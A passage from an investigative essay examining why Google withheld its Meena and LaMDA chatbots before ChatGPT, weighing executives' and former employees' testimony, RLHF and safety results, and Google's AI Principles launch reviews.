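The improvement in truthfulness and safety was less complete. In tasks such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no better without that request and much worse when asked to be toxic. OpenAI's researchers wrote that their models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", yet customers were already using them through an interface for outside developers.

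In September 2022, DeepMind published its results for Sparrow, the chatbot it did not release. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) combined RLHF with 23 rules, such as not making threats or offering financial advice. Sparrow could also look up evidence with Google Search and show it to the user. Testers tried to make it break a particular rule and succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. When Sparrow cited evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 percent of the time.

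Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, and medical or legal advice. The researchers suspected that they had collected too little data on these rules, and that Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a forbidden answer. They wrote that the rules needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

The percentages for the three models measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. LaMDA's groundedness score covers all replies with factual claims, while Sparrow's score covers only answers it presented with evidence. InstructGPT's error rate comes from tasks where the user supplied the facts. But all three models still made things up, and none was reliably safe.

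LaMDA may well have been ready in 2022 if a chatbot only had to be about as reliable as products already in use, but not if it had to be as safe and accurate as a careful person. Still, OpenAI had admitted most of InstructGPT's early users from a waitlist. A chatbot for the general public would reach many people who knew less about its faults than those users did, which is a reason to hold it to a higher standard.

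### Pichai's claim about RLHF

Pichai said in the Cheeky Pint interview that LaMDA was restricted because there was no complete RLHF version. He also called the version he saw "a lot more toxic", but did not say what he was comparing it with. The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) covered his remarks that April.

The papers support his claim about the training. Glaese and colleagues noted that LaMDA used supervised learning and ranking instead of reinforcement learning. The workers who rated LaMDA's replies judged each one separately rather than choosing between alternatives. Google used their judgments mainly to filter and rank LaMDA's drafts, whereas RLHF adjusts the model itself. However, both papers describe LaMDA as it was in January 2022, so they do not rule out unpublished RLHF work at Google later that year.

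It is less clear that the missing RLHF explains the toxicity, because RLHF can make a chatbot less toxic only if its developers train it for that. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the least toxic model was one trained only to imitate human-written answers, although evaluators also liked its replies least. DeepMind found that rewarding Sparrow only for replies that people preferred made it break more rules. It became safer when the researchers also rewarded it for following the rules and trained it on conversations designed to provoke violations.

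DeepMind also had a chatbot trained with RLHF two months before ChatGPT came out, but did not release it to the public. The lack of RLHF therefore cannot explain every decision at Alphabet. It is an even weaker explanation for the refusal to release Meena in January 2020. Researchers had by then applied RLHF to narrower tasks such as summarizing text, but Google's stated concerns about Meena were safety and bias, not a missing stage of training. Pichai identified something LaMDA lacked, but he did so more than three years after ChatGPT had shown how well RLHF could work in a chatbot.

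### Whether unreadiness was a choice

A company that wanted to release LaMDA could have paid for the missing training, which required little computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 percent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Google had used slightly more computing to train LaMDA than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so a similar RLHF run would have added about 1.5 percent to LaMDA's total.

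Google could also collect people's judgments. For LaMDA, 116 people worked on the safety labels alone, while OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. Google's researchers reported significant progress from fine-tuning data that amounted to less than 0.001 percent of the original training data, and they expected further gains from more data.

These figures leave out some of the difficulty. They exclude the experiments needed to make a training run work, although OpenAI said its total cost, including experiments and data collection, was a fraction of what it had spent on GPT-3. The LaMDA team found that collecting good judgments from people was expensive, slow and complicated. Google would also have had to assign researchers who could have worked on something else. But a rich company can overcome these obstacles if it considers the product important.

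OpenAI did have one advantage that was hard to buy, which was knowing what users wanted. Many of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions. About 57 percent of their requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent were for classifying text or answering questions, the tasks that dominated public research datasets. InstructGPT did better on customers' prompts than models fine-tuned on those datasets. By keeping LaMDA from the public, Google gave up an important source of information about how to improve it.

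Google could have begun collecting requests to train on without a public release. OpenAI's contractors wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models, and DeepMind trained Sparrow with paid participants. Thousands of Google employees were using LaMDA, and their requests were enough to start with, though they might have differed from the public's.

In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Google opened a waitlist for Bard so that more people could try the chatbot and give feedback (Fortune, 2023). Google soon moved Bard from LaMDA to a larger model, PaLM. In early April, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that Bard was easy to trick into producing misinformation (Fortune, 2023). Later that month, Pichai said in an interview that no one in the field had yet solved hallucination (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

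Google thus released a LaMDA-based chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's launch, without having solved one of LaMDA's main faults. If Google added RLHF during those months, the work was quick once the company made it a priority, unless it was already well under way. If Google released the chatbot without RLHF, then RLHF was never essential for a release. Either way, LaMDA's flaws in 2022 were real but do not fully explain why Google waited. A company held back only by safety concerns would have had a strong reason to fix those flaws sooner. The slow progress is easier to explain if Google's leaders did not expect a chatbot to matter much, did not want one to compete with Search, or had put nobody in charge of preparing one for release.

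## What people inside Google have said, and when

At least eleven current and former Google employees have publicly explained why the company held back its chatbots or described its plans for releasing them. Only one, Zoubin Ghahramani, gave his reasons before ChatGPT came out. The others knew that Google had missed a huge success, and most had a personal or commercial interest in how people explained the delay.

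| Witness | When | Post at the time | Stake in the answer | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoubin Ghahramani | November 2022, before ChatGPT | Vice president of research at Google | Represented Google to the press, but had no missed success to excuse | Principled caution |
| Jeff Dean | December 2022 | Head of Google's AI division | Had to defend past decisions to employees | Reputational caution |
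| Sundar Pichai | December 2022 | Chief executive of Google | Had to defend past decisions to employees | Principled and reputational caution |
| Noam Shazeer | January 2023 | Co-founder of Character Technologies | Competed with Google | Inertia or caution; he did not say which |
| Timnit Gebru | January 2023 | Head of an AI research institute | In dispute with Google over how she left | Reputational caution, with too little profit in prospect |
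| Blake Lemoine | January and March 2023 | Former Google engineer | Google had fired him | Fear of controversy in May 2022, but no settled refusal |
| Gaurav Nemade | March and October 2023 | Former product manager for the chatbot | Had worked on a product that never came out | Principled caution as the stated reason, reputational caution as the real worry |
| Jeff Dean | February 2025 | Google's chief scientist | Shared responsibility for the delay | Reputational caution and misjudged demand |
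| Noam Shazeer | February 2025 | Co-leader of Gemini, Google's newer family of models | Worked for Google again | Misjudged demand |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 2025 | Head of Microsoft's AI business | Competed with Google and had wanted a launch | Caution, cannibalization and misjudged demand |
| Sergey Brin | 2024 and December 2025 | Co-founder of Google and board member | Was helping to build Gemini | Reputational caution and underinvestment |
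| Demis Hassabis | Biography of March 2026 | Head of Google DeepMind | Led a laboratory that OpenAI had overtaken | Principled caution and doubts about the technology |
| Sundar Pichai | April 2026 | Chief executive of Google | Had final responsibility for the delay | Caution about quality, and a missed signal |
| Thibault Sottiaux | August 2026 | Engineering lead for Codex, OpenAI's coding product | Worked for Google's rival | Cannibalization |

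### Ghahramani's warning before ChatGPT

Ghahramani spoke to the Associated Press four weeks before ChatGPT's release. He asked whether Google wanted to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" and answered that it would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that".

Ghahramani described the danger of a flood of machine-made material, which would harm readers without necessarily embarrassing Google. His answer therefore fits principled caution better than reputational caution. But Google also had a commercial interest in the problem, because a web full of machine-written junk would make its search results worse. Ghahramani himself mentioned the company's stake in "information quality".

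Ghahramani's statement has two other limits. As a vice president talking to a news agency, he was expected to sound responsible. He also ruled out only the most extreme option, a release with no controls, and did not explain why Google could not offer a general chatbot with restrictions like ChatGPT's, which OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests.

He also gave no sign that Google was giving up anything valuable. When asked about the excitement over OpenAI's image generator, he joked that it was "a little bit annoying" because Google had developed much of the technology. That is only a small loss of recognition. He may have been sincere about the harm, but he had not yet had to hold that position while Google lost a lot of money.

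### The December 2022 staff meeting

Weeks later, employees asked Dean and Pichai whether Google had missed its chance. Dean answered that Google had more "reputational risk" than a start-up. His answer is credible partly because he could have given a more flattering one by talking only about protecting users.

Dean's example of a chatbot's mistakes also suggests a fear of ridicule. According to 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023*, he said that a model unsure of its facts might announce that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. That error would harm hardly anyone, but people would laugh at the company. However, Dean was joking with his staff, and one joke is weak evidence of what had worried executives in 2020 or 2021.

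Pichai told the meeting that Google had to be "bold and responsible" and that 2023 would be a turning point for AI in conversation and search. He was defending the delay while announcing its end. By late January, Google had proposed a quicker way to assess the potential harms of AI products, according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

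### The people who wanted a release

Nemade is the only named member of the chatbot team who has said why Google's leaders refused a release. In March 2023 he said they had rejected a limited release of Meena because it fell short of the AI Principles. That October, in an interview with Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he emphasized public relations and the memory of Tay, Microsoft's abusive chatbot, as the main obstacles. He said PR was "always top of mind for leaders", while OpenAI hardly cared about it.

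Leaders cited the AI Principles, while Nemade believed they were worried about bad headlines. These accounts are compatible. Executives who feared bad headlines could have used the principles as a respectable reason to refuse. They could also have meant what they said, and Nemade had no way to be sure. He is a good witness to the decision about Meena but a weaker one to later decisions about LaMDA, because he stopped working on the chatbot in 2020.

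Other employees shared his suspicion. They told the Post they were frustrated with Google's safety process partly because they felt that fear of bad publicity, for example over a biased model, kept the company from ever turning its most advanced AI into products.

Gebru, who had helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the dispute over her paper on language models in 2020, went further. In her view, Google was slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation until ChatGPT threatened its core business. Her opinion is informed, but she took no part in those decisions. She did know firsthand how much influence her own team had. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said.

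If Gebru is right that Google's ethicists lacked real power, the refusals to launch must have come from executives, who also had the company's interests to consider. Her dispute with Google is a reason to treat her account with care, but if the ethicists had held real power, Google could presumably point to a profitable launch they had stopped.

Shazeer was running a competitor to Google in January 2023 when he said in a video interview that the chatbot had caused a stir inside the company and that he and De Freitas decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup", according to Fox Business. He did not elaborate, and his remark is consistent with slow approvals, timid executives, or both.

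Two years later, Noam Shazeer was back at Google when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, whether the company regretted publishing the Transformer. Shazeer replied that Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, which often became visible through what other companies did. The question was about publishing research, so his answer only indirectly explains the decision not to release a chatbot. He was also more forgiving of Google than his own experience warrants, since he had seen the opportunity early enough to leave the company to pursue it.

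Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later worked at Google, has given the fullest description of the disagreement. He said in a 2025 podcast interview, reported in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who argued that LaMDA would never be safe, would always hallucinate and would undermine the search business. He said the other half thought it was the future of search and were desperate to release it.

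Suleyman attributed the objections about safety and search revenue to the same people, as one would expect if several motives were each enough to make Google wait. But he was describing opinion around the company, and did not say which objection persuaded the executives who made the decision. He added that "they just couldn't get their heads around it", which sounds more like a failure of imagination than a calculation about advertising.

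He also had reasons to tell the story this way, since by 2025 he was running Microsoft's AI business and his account places him among the people who had been right. ITPro described him as still at Google when ChatGPT appeared, but the same article says that he had launched a start-up, Inflection AI, several months earlier. He cannot speak from experience about Google's decisions in the last months before ChatGPT.

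Hindsight may also have improved Suleyman's memory of LaMDA, which he called "just incredible". Robin Sloan, a novelist who tested Wordcraft before ChatGPT came out, found it impressive at first, then disappointing in countless small ways, and concluded that it was of little use to him. Writing fiction is a harder test than chatting, but Sloan had no career to justify and no rival product to sell. His experience suggests that a reasonable person who tried Google's technology in 2022 might not have expected it to become hugely popular.

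### Whether Google was about to launch LaMDA

Lemoine says Google dropped a release in May 2022. He has also described a plan to open LaMDA fully to the public at the end of that year, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

The later plan matters more because, if it existed, Google had no settled objection to a public chatbot by 2022, and OpenAI beat Google by only a few weeks. Explanations that depend on a firm refusal, whether to protect users or advertising, would then apply mainly to 2020 and 2021.

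There are good reasons to doubt Lemoine's claim. Google put him on leave in early June, so he could have known firsthand only what people intended in the first half of the year, and launch dates slip. Ghahramani's comments in November are also hard to reconcile with a full release in December, unless Google planned tight controls or had not told its vice president of research.

Nemade was convinced that Google would have held the technology back without pressure from OpenAI, but he had left the project two years earlier. Pichai's account loosely agrees with Lemoine's. In his Cheeky Pint interview, Pichai said that Google was "figuring out how to get it out", and imagined another universe in which it released its own version about nine months later. A chief executive would rather have been overtaken while preparing a launch than have had no plan. But Pichai and Lemoine, an engineer Google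 fired, have few interests in common, and both remember preparations for some kind of release.

Neither man has cited a launch date from a document, and Pichai had not promised Shazeer and De Freitas a release in 2021. Google's intentions may have changed over the following year, or "figuring out" may have meant little more than AI Test Kitchen.

### Judging a chatbot as a search engine

In the February 2025 interview, Dean told Patel that Google had looked at chatbots "from a search perspective". He said a search engine should ideally be right every time, and the models were nowhere near that. They also produced offensive output, which Google wanted to fix before a release. He admitted that Google had not quite appreciated how useful chatbots could be for "things you wouldn't ask a search engine", such as drafting a note to a vet or summarizing a text.

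Pichai gave a similar account in April 2026. He cited the toxicity of the version he had seen and a "search quality bias" that perhaps made Google set a higher bar than others for an acceptable product.

In Dean's account, Google held its chatbots to a high standard because it misjudged what people wanted from them. LaMDA got facts wrong far too often for a search engine, but that mattered much less for rewording a letter. Executives who thought of a chatbot mainly as a way to answer questions would set a standard it could not meet, and would think they were being careful.

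Dean's admission deserves some weight because it reflects badly on him. He led Google's AI division from 2018 to 2023, so he was among the people who should have noticed. His account of high standards deserves less weight because most managers would willingly say they had them. His phrase "a search perspective" referred to accuracy, not advertising, and he said nothing about revenue.

Nemade's team had listed several other uses for chatbots, including video-game characters with complex personalities and a bot that would phone people to rescue them from awkward situations. According to the Post, employees had sent memos for years proposing chat functions in search, which they considered an obvious next step. De Freitas and Shazeer told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionize how people searched and used computers.

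Dean recalled that many employees had enjoyed talking to Meena over lunch while stuck at home during the pandemic. Google's leaders therefore had hints of the demand. If they misjudged it, they either had not heard the ideas or were not convinced by them.

Pichai suggested another reason they might have been unconvinced. He said OpenAI was lucky to see its models working on code through GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing programs. Improvement between models was probably more obvious in coding than in ordinary language, so OpenAI may have had a signal that Google missed. This is plausible, but it explains confidence in the technology's progress better than it explains a decision about a chatbot that thousands of Google employees could already try.

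Dean's remarks returned to the news in August 2026, when he left Google to co-found a start-up. Mint's *Despite creating AI chatbot LMChat before OpenAI's ChatGPT* presented them as a 5 August disclosure about LMChat, a chatbot associated with DeepMind. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) also covered them that week. The remarks match the 2025 interview almost word for word, in which he called the chatbot Meena. He had therefore already said this while at Google, and his remarks do not confirm that LMChat existed.

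### Brin and Hassabis on misjudging language models

In a December 2025 talk, recorded as Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures*, Brin said that Google had "messed up" after publishing the Transformer paper. He said the company did not take the invention seriously enough or invest enough in computing power to build larger models, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He had made a similar admission in 2024.

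Brin's second reason, that chatbots say dumb things, supports the view that Google was being cautious about its reputation, since saying dumb things is more embarrassing than dangerous. Underinvestment is a separate failing that would help explain why LaMDA still lacked some of its training in 2022.

Brin's admission went against his own interest, which usually makes a statement more believable, but he risked little by making it. Google had caught up by then, and his host at Stanford introduced it as a $4 trillion company at the forefront of AI. Admitting to excessive caution is also much less awkward than admitting to protecting a profitable business from competition. Brin had given up his executive post at Alphabet in December 2019, before the Meena paper came out, so he may have been judging other people's decisions.

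Hassabis doubted the technology for more philosophical reasons, which he discussed at length with Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026. In a chapter that UX Magazine published as *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis explained that he had expected language alone to teach a machine too little about the world. Someone who has never lifted anything can read that a glass is heavy without knowing what heaviness feels like. Researchers call this the grounding problem, and Hassabis said it was "the first thing I misjudged". He now thinks that language models pick up some of this grounding from the people who give them feedback.

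He had also assumed that human behavior was too varied for any collection of text to capture, but the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet turned out to cover most of it. That surprised him so much that he calls the models "unreasonably effective".

These doubts were about whether language models could lead to general intelligence, not whether people would use a chatbot. They would still have made a chatbot a low priority for a laboratory that wanted to build general intelligence. But they may have faded well before ChatGPT. Rosa Del Mar's *Race Dynamics And Safety Coordination Failure* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, says that the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 made Hassabis reconsider.

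Mallaby also describes principled caution at DeepMind in *掌握Google大腦的諾貝爾獎得主*, a Chinese-language extract from the book. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, wanted to push ahead with research on large language models but be careful about releasing them, and Hassabis backed him. The extract also attributes big companies' restraint to a less noble motive, the fear that an out-of-control AI could damage their brands. It says Google fired Lemoine to avoid alarming the public, though the company cited breaches of data security.

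Hassabis has since said that he wanted to keep AI in the laboratory for longer and concentrate on science. In The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*, he added that every major laboratory had an equivalent system at the time and OpenAI merely released its own first. This account is flattering to him because it presents a defeat as a choice. His support for Irving is better evidence because he gave it before ChatGPT, but the account of it comes from a biographer who spent many hours with him.

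According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, Mallaby's book blames Google more than Hassabis for the company's later trouble with language models, citing its size, internal power struggles and aversion to risk. The reviewer considers this too kind to Hassabis and points out that Google invented the Transformer and recruited extraordinary researchers. That record shows that Google could do research, but it is a weak reply to the charge of inertia, which concerns what happened when someone tried to turn the research into a product.

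### LMChat and the search business

The most direct accusation that Google was protecting search came from Sottiaux. He worked at DeepMind for six years, in roles including AI infrastructure and machine-learning engineering, before moving to OpenAI. In early August 2026, he wrote on X that DeepMind had built a product similar to ChatGPT a year before ChatGPT's release. It was first called LMChat and later had another code name.

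He said DeepMind never released the chatbot because the company worried that it would compete with Google Search. He also described a rule against DeepMind launching products that might disrupt Google's existing business. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the post in *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人* (2026), without a reply from Google.

Sottiaux's employer benefits if people believe that Google suppressed a chatbot to protect its profits. He spoke nearly five years after the events, and an engineer may know that a product did not launch but not have heard executives say why. He has not published the rule or named the person who applied it.

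On the other hand, he gave the project's name, an approximate date and the content of a rule. Many of his former colleagues could contradict these details, so telling a false story would be risky. A written copy of the rule would be stronger evidence of cannibalization than anything else an insider has said, because it would show that Google had decided in advance to put its existing business first.

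Even then, the purpose of a ban on disruptive launches by DeepMind would be unclear. It might have been meant to protect advertising revenue, or simply to reserve consumer products for the divisions that ran them. The ban also would not explain why Google held back Meena and LaMDA, which a different part of the company developed. Nor is it clear how LMChat was related to DeepMind's Sparrow, whose researchers gave their own safety reasons for holding back.

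Current and former employees also mentioned search, telling the Journal that years of controversy had made executives wary of how public demonstrations might affect Google's reputation and its search advertising. Employees told the Post that a single answer leaves less room for ads and could make Google more liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarized. They regarded these as legitimate reasons to change search slowly. But Suleyman and Sottiaux, the named people who have cited the threat to search as a reason for the delay, were both working for competitors when they did so.

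### Where opponents agree

People with opposite interests agree that Google was afraid of what a chatbot might say under its name. Dean and Brin have said so from inside the company, and Nemade and Gebru from outside it. Google's defenders gain by calling this fear responsible, and its critics by calling it vanity, but neither group needed to invent it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be, because by 2023 the story of Tay was a standard explanation for corporate caution, and later witnesses had read the earlier accounts.

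Insiders similarly agree that Google's leaders underestimated chatbots. Dean admits it, Suleyman complains of it, and Gebru's claim that Google expected too little business from a release is much the same. Dean's account carries the most weight because he was admitting his own mistake. But an honest misjudgment is easier to confess than a deliberate attempt to protect a monopoly, so his admission doesn't rule out such an attempt.

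Rivals and unnamed employees cite the threat to search revenue as a reason for the delay, while Google's own leaders explain the delay without mentioning it. This pattern would appear if the rivals were exaggerating, but also if the leaders were leaving out the most damaging part, so testimony alone cannot settle the question. A record from before ChatGPT of an executive weighing a chatbot against lost searches would be much stronger evidence.

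Interviews are also a poor way to detect organizational inertia. When interviewers ask why Google did not launch a chatbot, people give reasons, even if nobody ever made a decision. The executives who turned down Meena in 2020 have not described that discussion in public, and neither Nemade nor the Journal's sources named them. The available accounts come mostly from people who asked for permission, and they may not have known whether anyone had objected or the request had only been delayed.

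## Launch reviews before and after ChatGPT

Google's launch reviews can help show whether someone objected to its chatbots or the proposals merely stalled. From 2018 the company regularly published accounts of how it applied its AI Principles, including examples of projects that reviewers changed or stopped. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google loosened its standards while its models still had most of their known faults, which makes that period a useful test of the reviews.

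### How Google approved an AI product

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) described three tiers of review. A difficult project could pass through all of them.

1. The product team's own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety looked for problems during development.
2. A central Responsible Innovation team led ethics reviews based on the AI Principles. Google Cloud and the health and hardware divisions had their own review bodies, and a Privacy Advisory Council checked every project for privacy risks.
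3. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, decided the hardest cases and set policies for several products at once.

The council's members included Jeff Dean and Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, according to The New York Times. Executives responsible for the business, rather than the company's ethicists, therefore had the final say on difficult products.

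Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a presentation to a Japanese ministry, described an ethics review in four stages. At intake, an employee asked for a review or the central team picked out a risky project, and reviewers decided which principles applied. They then weighed the likely benefits and harms and looked for earlier decisions on similar projects. If they found a problem, specialists suggested changes and the product team adjusted its plans. Finally, the central team decided how to proceed, or passed the case to the council if it could affect several products. The council could order major changes or stop the project, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020).

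Lawyers worked on the central review team and advised product teams on legal compliance, and Walker, also a lawyer, sat on the council. Communications staff appear less often in Google's accounts of product reviews, but they had a formal role in research. In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

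Many Google products could launch without an ethics review. Google wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022) that a team "can request" one before a launch. Two employees cited in Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) said the reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except those for research papers, Google Cloud's products and deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

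Large language models became another exception in 2021, when the council ruled that research on them could continue cautiously but that Google should launch them only after a full AI Principles review. The ruling came too late to explain why Google refused to release Meena in January 2020.

### What the reviewers stopped

By December 2018 Google had completed more than 100 reviews and found most projects in line with its AI principles. It reviewed hundreds more in each of the next two years. In 2022 most projects could launch if their teams followed the reviewers' suggestions, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

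Reviewers therefore usually changed a product instead of killing it. When they did hold something back, they often let a safer part of the project continue, as in these cases from Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the later yearly reports and Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021):

| Year | Project | What Google held back | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Face recognition for Google Cloud customers | A general-purpose service | Later, a tool that recognized celebrities, for vetted media companies |
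| 2019 | A system that learned new voices from little data | The code and trained models | A research paper |
| 2020 | A study of ways to fool deepfake detectors | The researchers' model | A research paper |
| 2020 | Services that infer people's emotions | New services | An older tool that recognized four facial expressions, which went under review in 2021 |
| 2020 | Custom AI to judge whether borrowers were creditworthy | All such deals at Google Cloud | Research on reducing bias, with a view to later products |
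| 2022 | Imagen and Parti, which turn text into images | A public release of Imagen | Internal tests with restrictions |

The refusal of the credit-scoring deals is the best evidence that reviewers exercised real judgment, because it kept Google out of a market that Google Cloud wanted to enter and thought could be worth billions of dollars a year. In October 2020 a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against a financial company's proposal, because a model trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, Reuters reported, and it adopted a policy of refusing all such deals until researchers found a way to deal with the bias.

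Still, concern for borrowers may not have been the only motive for the decision, since a biased lending system could have embarrassed Google or led to a lawsuit. The committee also didn't face determined opposition from sales, as one of its members and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a general ruling. And this was Google Cloud, where ethics reviews were compulsory, while a consumer chatbot went through a different process.

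Google's treatment of its image generators looks even more like safety judgment, because it restricted them over specific harms and loosened the restriction after testing. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography, violence and stereotypes, so at first Google blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees complained that other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and showed that an existing classifier could pick out the realistic ones. With that evidence, they relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces.

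### Eleven reviews of LaMDA

LaMDA had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. Google mentioned them in connection with AI Test Kitchen, which had required several. Reviewers considered whether LaMDA was fair and factually accurate, and whether people would mistake it for a human. These concerns were sensible, and the LaMDA team's own tests supported the ones about fairness and accuracy.

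But eleven reviews could reflect either careful judgment or a slow process. Requiring many approvals can delay a launch even if no reviewer is especially cautious. Suppose a product needs six approvals, and each approver independently says yes 90 percent of the time. All six will say yes only about 53 percent of the time. If each approver takes three weeks and starts after the previous one finishes, even a product that all six approve will wait more than four months.

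The review method Google adopted in 2022 should have offered some protection against excessive caution. Reviewers estimated risk from the size, likelihood and frequency of a harm, but they also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google's example was a medical tool that might raise questions of fairness or privacy but could help doctors diagnose disease. The same reasoning could have favored a chatbot that helped people write letters or understand difficult texts. However, reviewers could properly weigh that benefit only if someone at Google had recognized it, and Dean later admitted that the company had not appreciated such uses.

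The published record shows that Google firmly refused face recognition and credit scoring, and openly explained why it was not releasing Imagen. It also shows that Google scrutinized LaMDA repeatedly and approved a small test. If an ethics reviewer vetoed a wider release that executives wanted, Google has not publicized it, even though doing so would have advertised its principles.

### The dispute over Gebru's paper

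A dispute over a research paper shows in more detail who at Google could overrule whom. In September 2020, about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Simonite (2021) reported in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that nobody invited the Ethical AI team, which Gebru led with Margaret Mitchell, although two other responsible-AI teams attended. A product manager led the discussion of ethics.

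That month Gebru began work on a paper about the dangers of such models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell and several others joined them. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarized its four main concerns:

- Training the models used a great deal of electricity and money.
- Developers could not check such huge collections of text for racist or sexist language.
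- Work on the models diverted effort from approaches that might achieve real understanding.
- Fluent text could easily deceive people.

The paper reported no new experiments. It mentioned BERT, which Google was already using in Search, more than a dozen times.

Google approved the paper on 8 October, a day after it was submitted for internal review, according to Vice. In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract it or remove her name and those of several team members. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable. Gebru's manager then read her a list of objections, including that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems.

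Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a transition. Google refused and ended her employment immediately. It still describes her departure as a resignation.

Dean said Google rejected the paper because it ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias, and because its authors had given Google a day to review it instead of the required two weeks. Neither reason is very convincing. Employees who supported Gebru cited internal data showing that 41 percent of approvals came after the deadline. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

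The dispute was over a research paper rather than a product, so it cannot show who blocked Meena or LaMDA. But it shows that executives could reopen a decision after the normal review had ended, without saying who had objected. Simonite could not establish exactly who decided to suppress the paper, or why. An employee whose chatbot proposal stalled at Google might easily have been unable to find out who stopped it, or why.

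The dispute also makes it harder to believe that Google held back only because it was concerned about language models. If Google feared these models enough to keep them from the public, it had reason to welcome a paper explaining their dangers. It could, without contradiction, withhold an open-ended chatbot and also think the paper unfair to BERT, which does not converse. But suppressing the criticism protected Google's reputation more than it protected Search users.

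One employee with experience of research reviews told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the company. That fits the view that Google's review process protected its main business. However, the employee was describing resistance to criticism of existing products, whereas fear of cannibalization would lead to resistance to new products that competed with them.

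Google's rules for research openly combined ethics with self-protection. According to an internal page quoted by Dave and Dastin, seemingly harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a study on content recommendations. In at least three cases, Google asked researchers not to present its technology negatively.

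### Bureaucracy and weak ethicists

Praveen Seshadri described what so many approvals were like for employees in *The maze is in the mouse*, an essay he published in February 2023, just after leaving Google. The company had bought his software business, AppSheet, three years earlier. He wrote that capable employees achieved little because they were stuck in a maze of launch processes, legal reviews and executive reviews, and that avoiding risk mattered more than anything else. He blamed the advertising business, saying its constant growth hid the company's other failings and left people with no sense of urgency.

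Seshadri worked in Google Cloud, not on chatbots, and he wrote after ChatGPT had made Google look slow. His essay is useful mainly because it suggests how advertising profits could cause delay even if nobody was trying to protect them. If the money comes in whether or not a product launches, an employee gains little by taking a risk on one. The resulting delay would be inertia, even though advertising profits caused it.

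A former employee described a similar obstacle to Bloomberg, this time in work on generative AI (models that produce text or images). Before ChatGPT, engineers could find it hard to get access to Google's most advanced models, so they often explored ideas with other companies' models and then looked for a way to build the product within Google's bureaucracy. Google may have had reasons to limit access, such as secrecy or the cost of computing. Protecting the public is a less likely reason, because the engineers were only experimenting.

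Research across the technology industry suggests that ethics staff rarely had the power to stop a product that executives wanted. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations and found that companies often dealt with ethical problems only under outside pressure, such as bad press, and gave employees few incentives to prevent them. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people and found that ethics workers struggled to get attention in companies that prioritized launches and measurable goals. These workers lost contacts in frequent reorganizations and took personal risks when they raised problems. Both studies kept their interviewees anonymous, so they cannot show how Google's reviewers fared.

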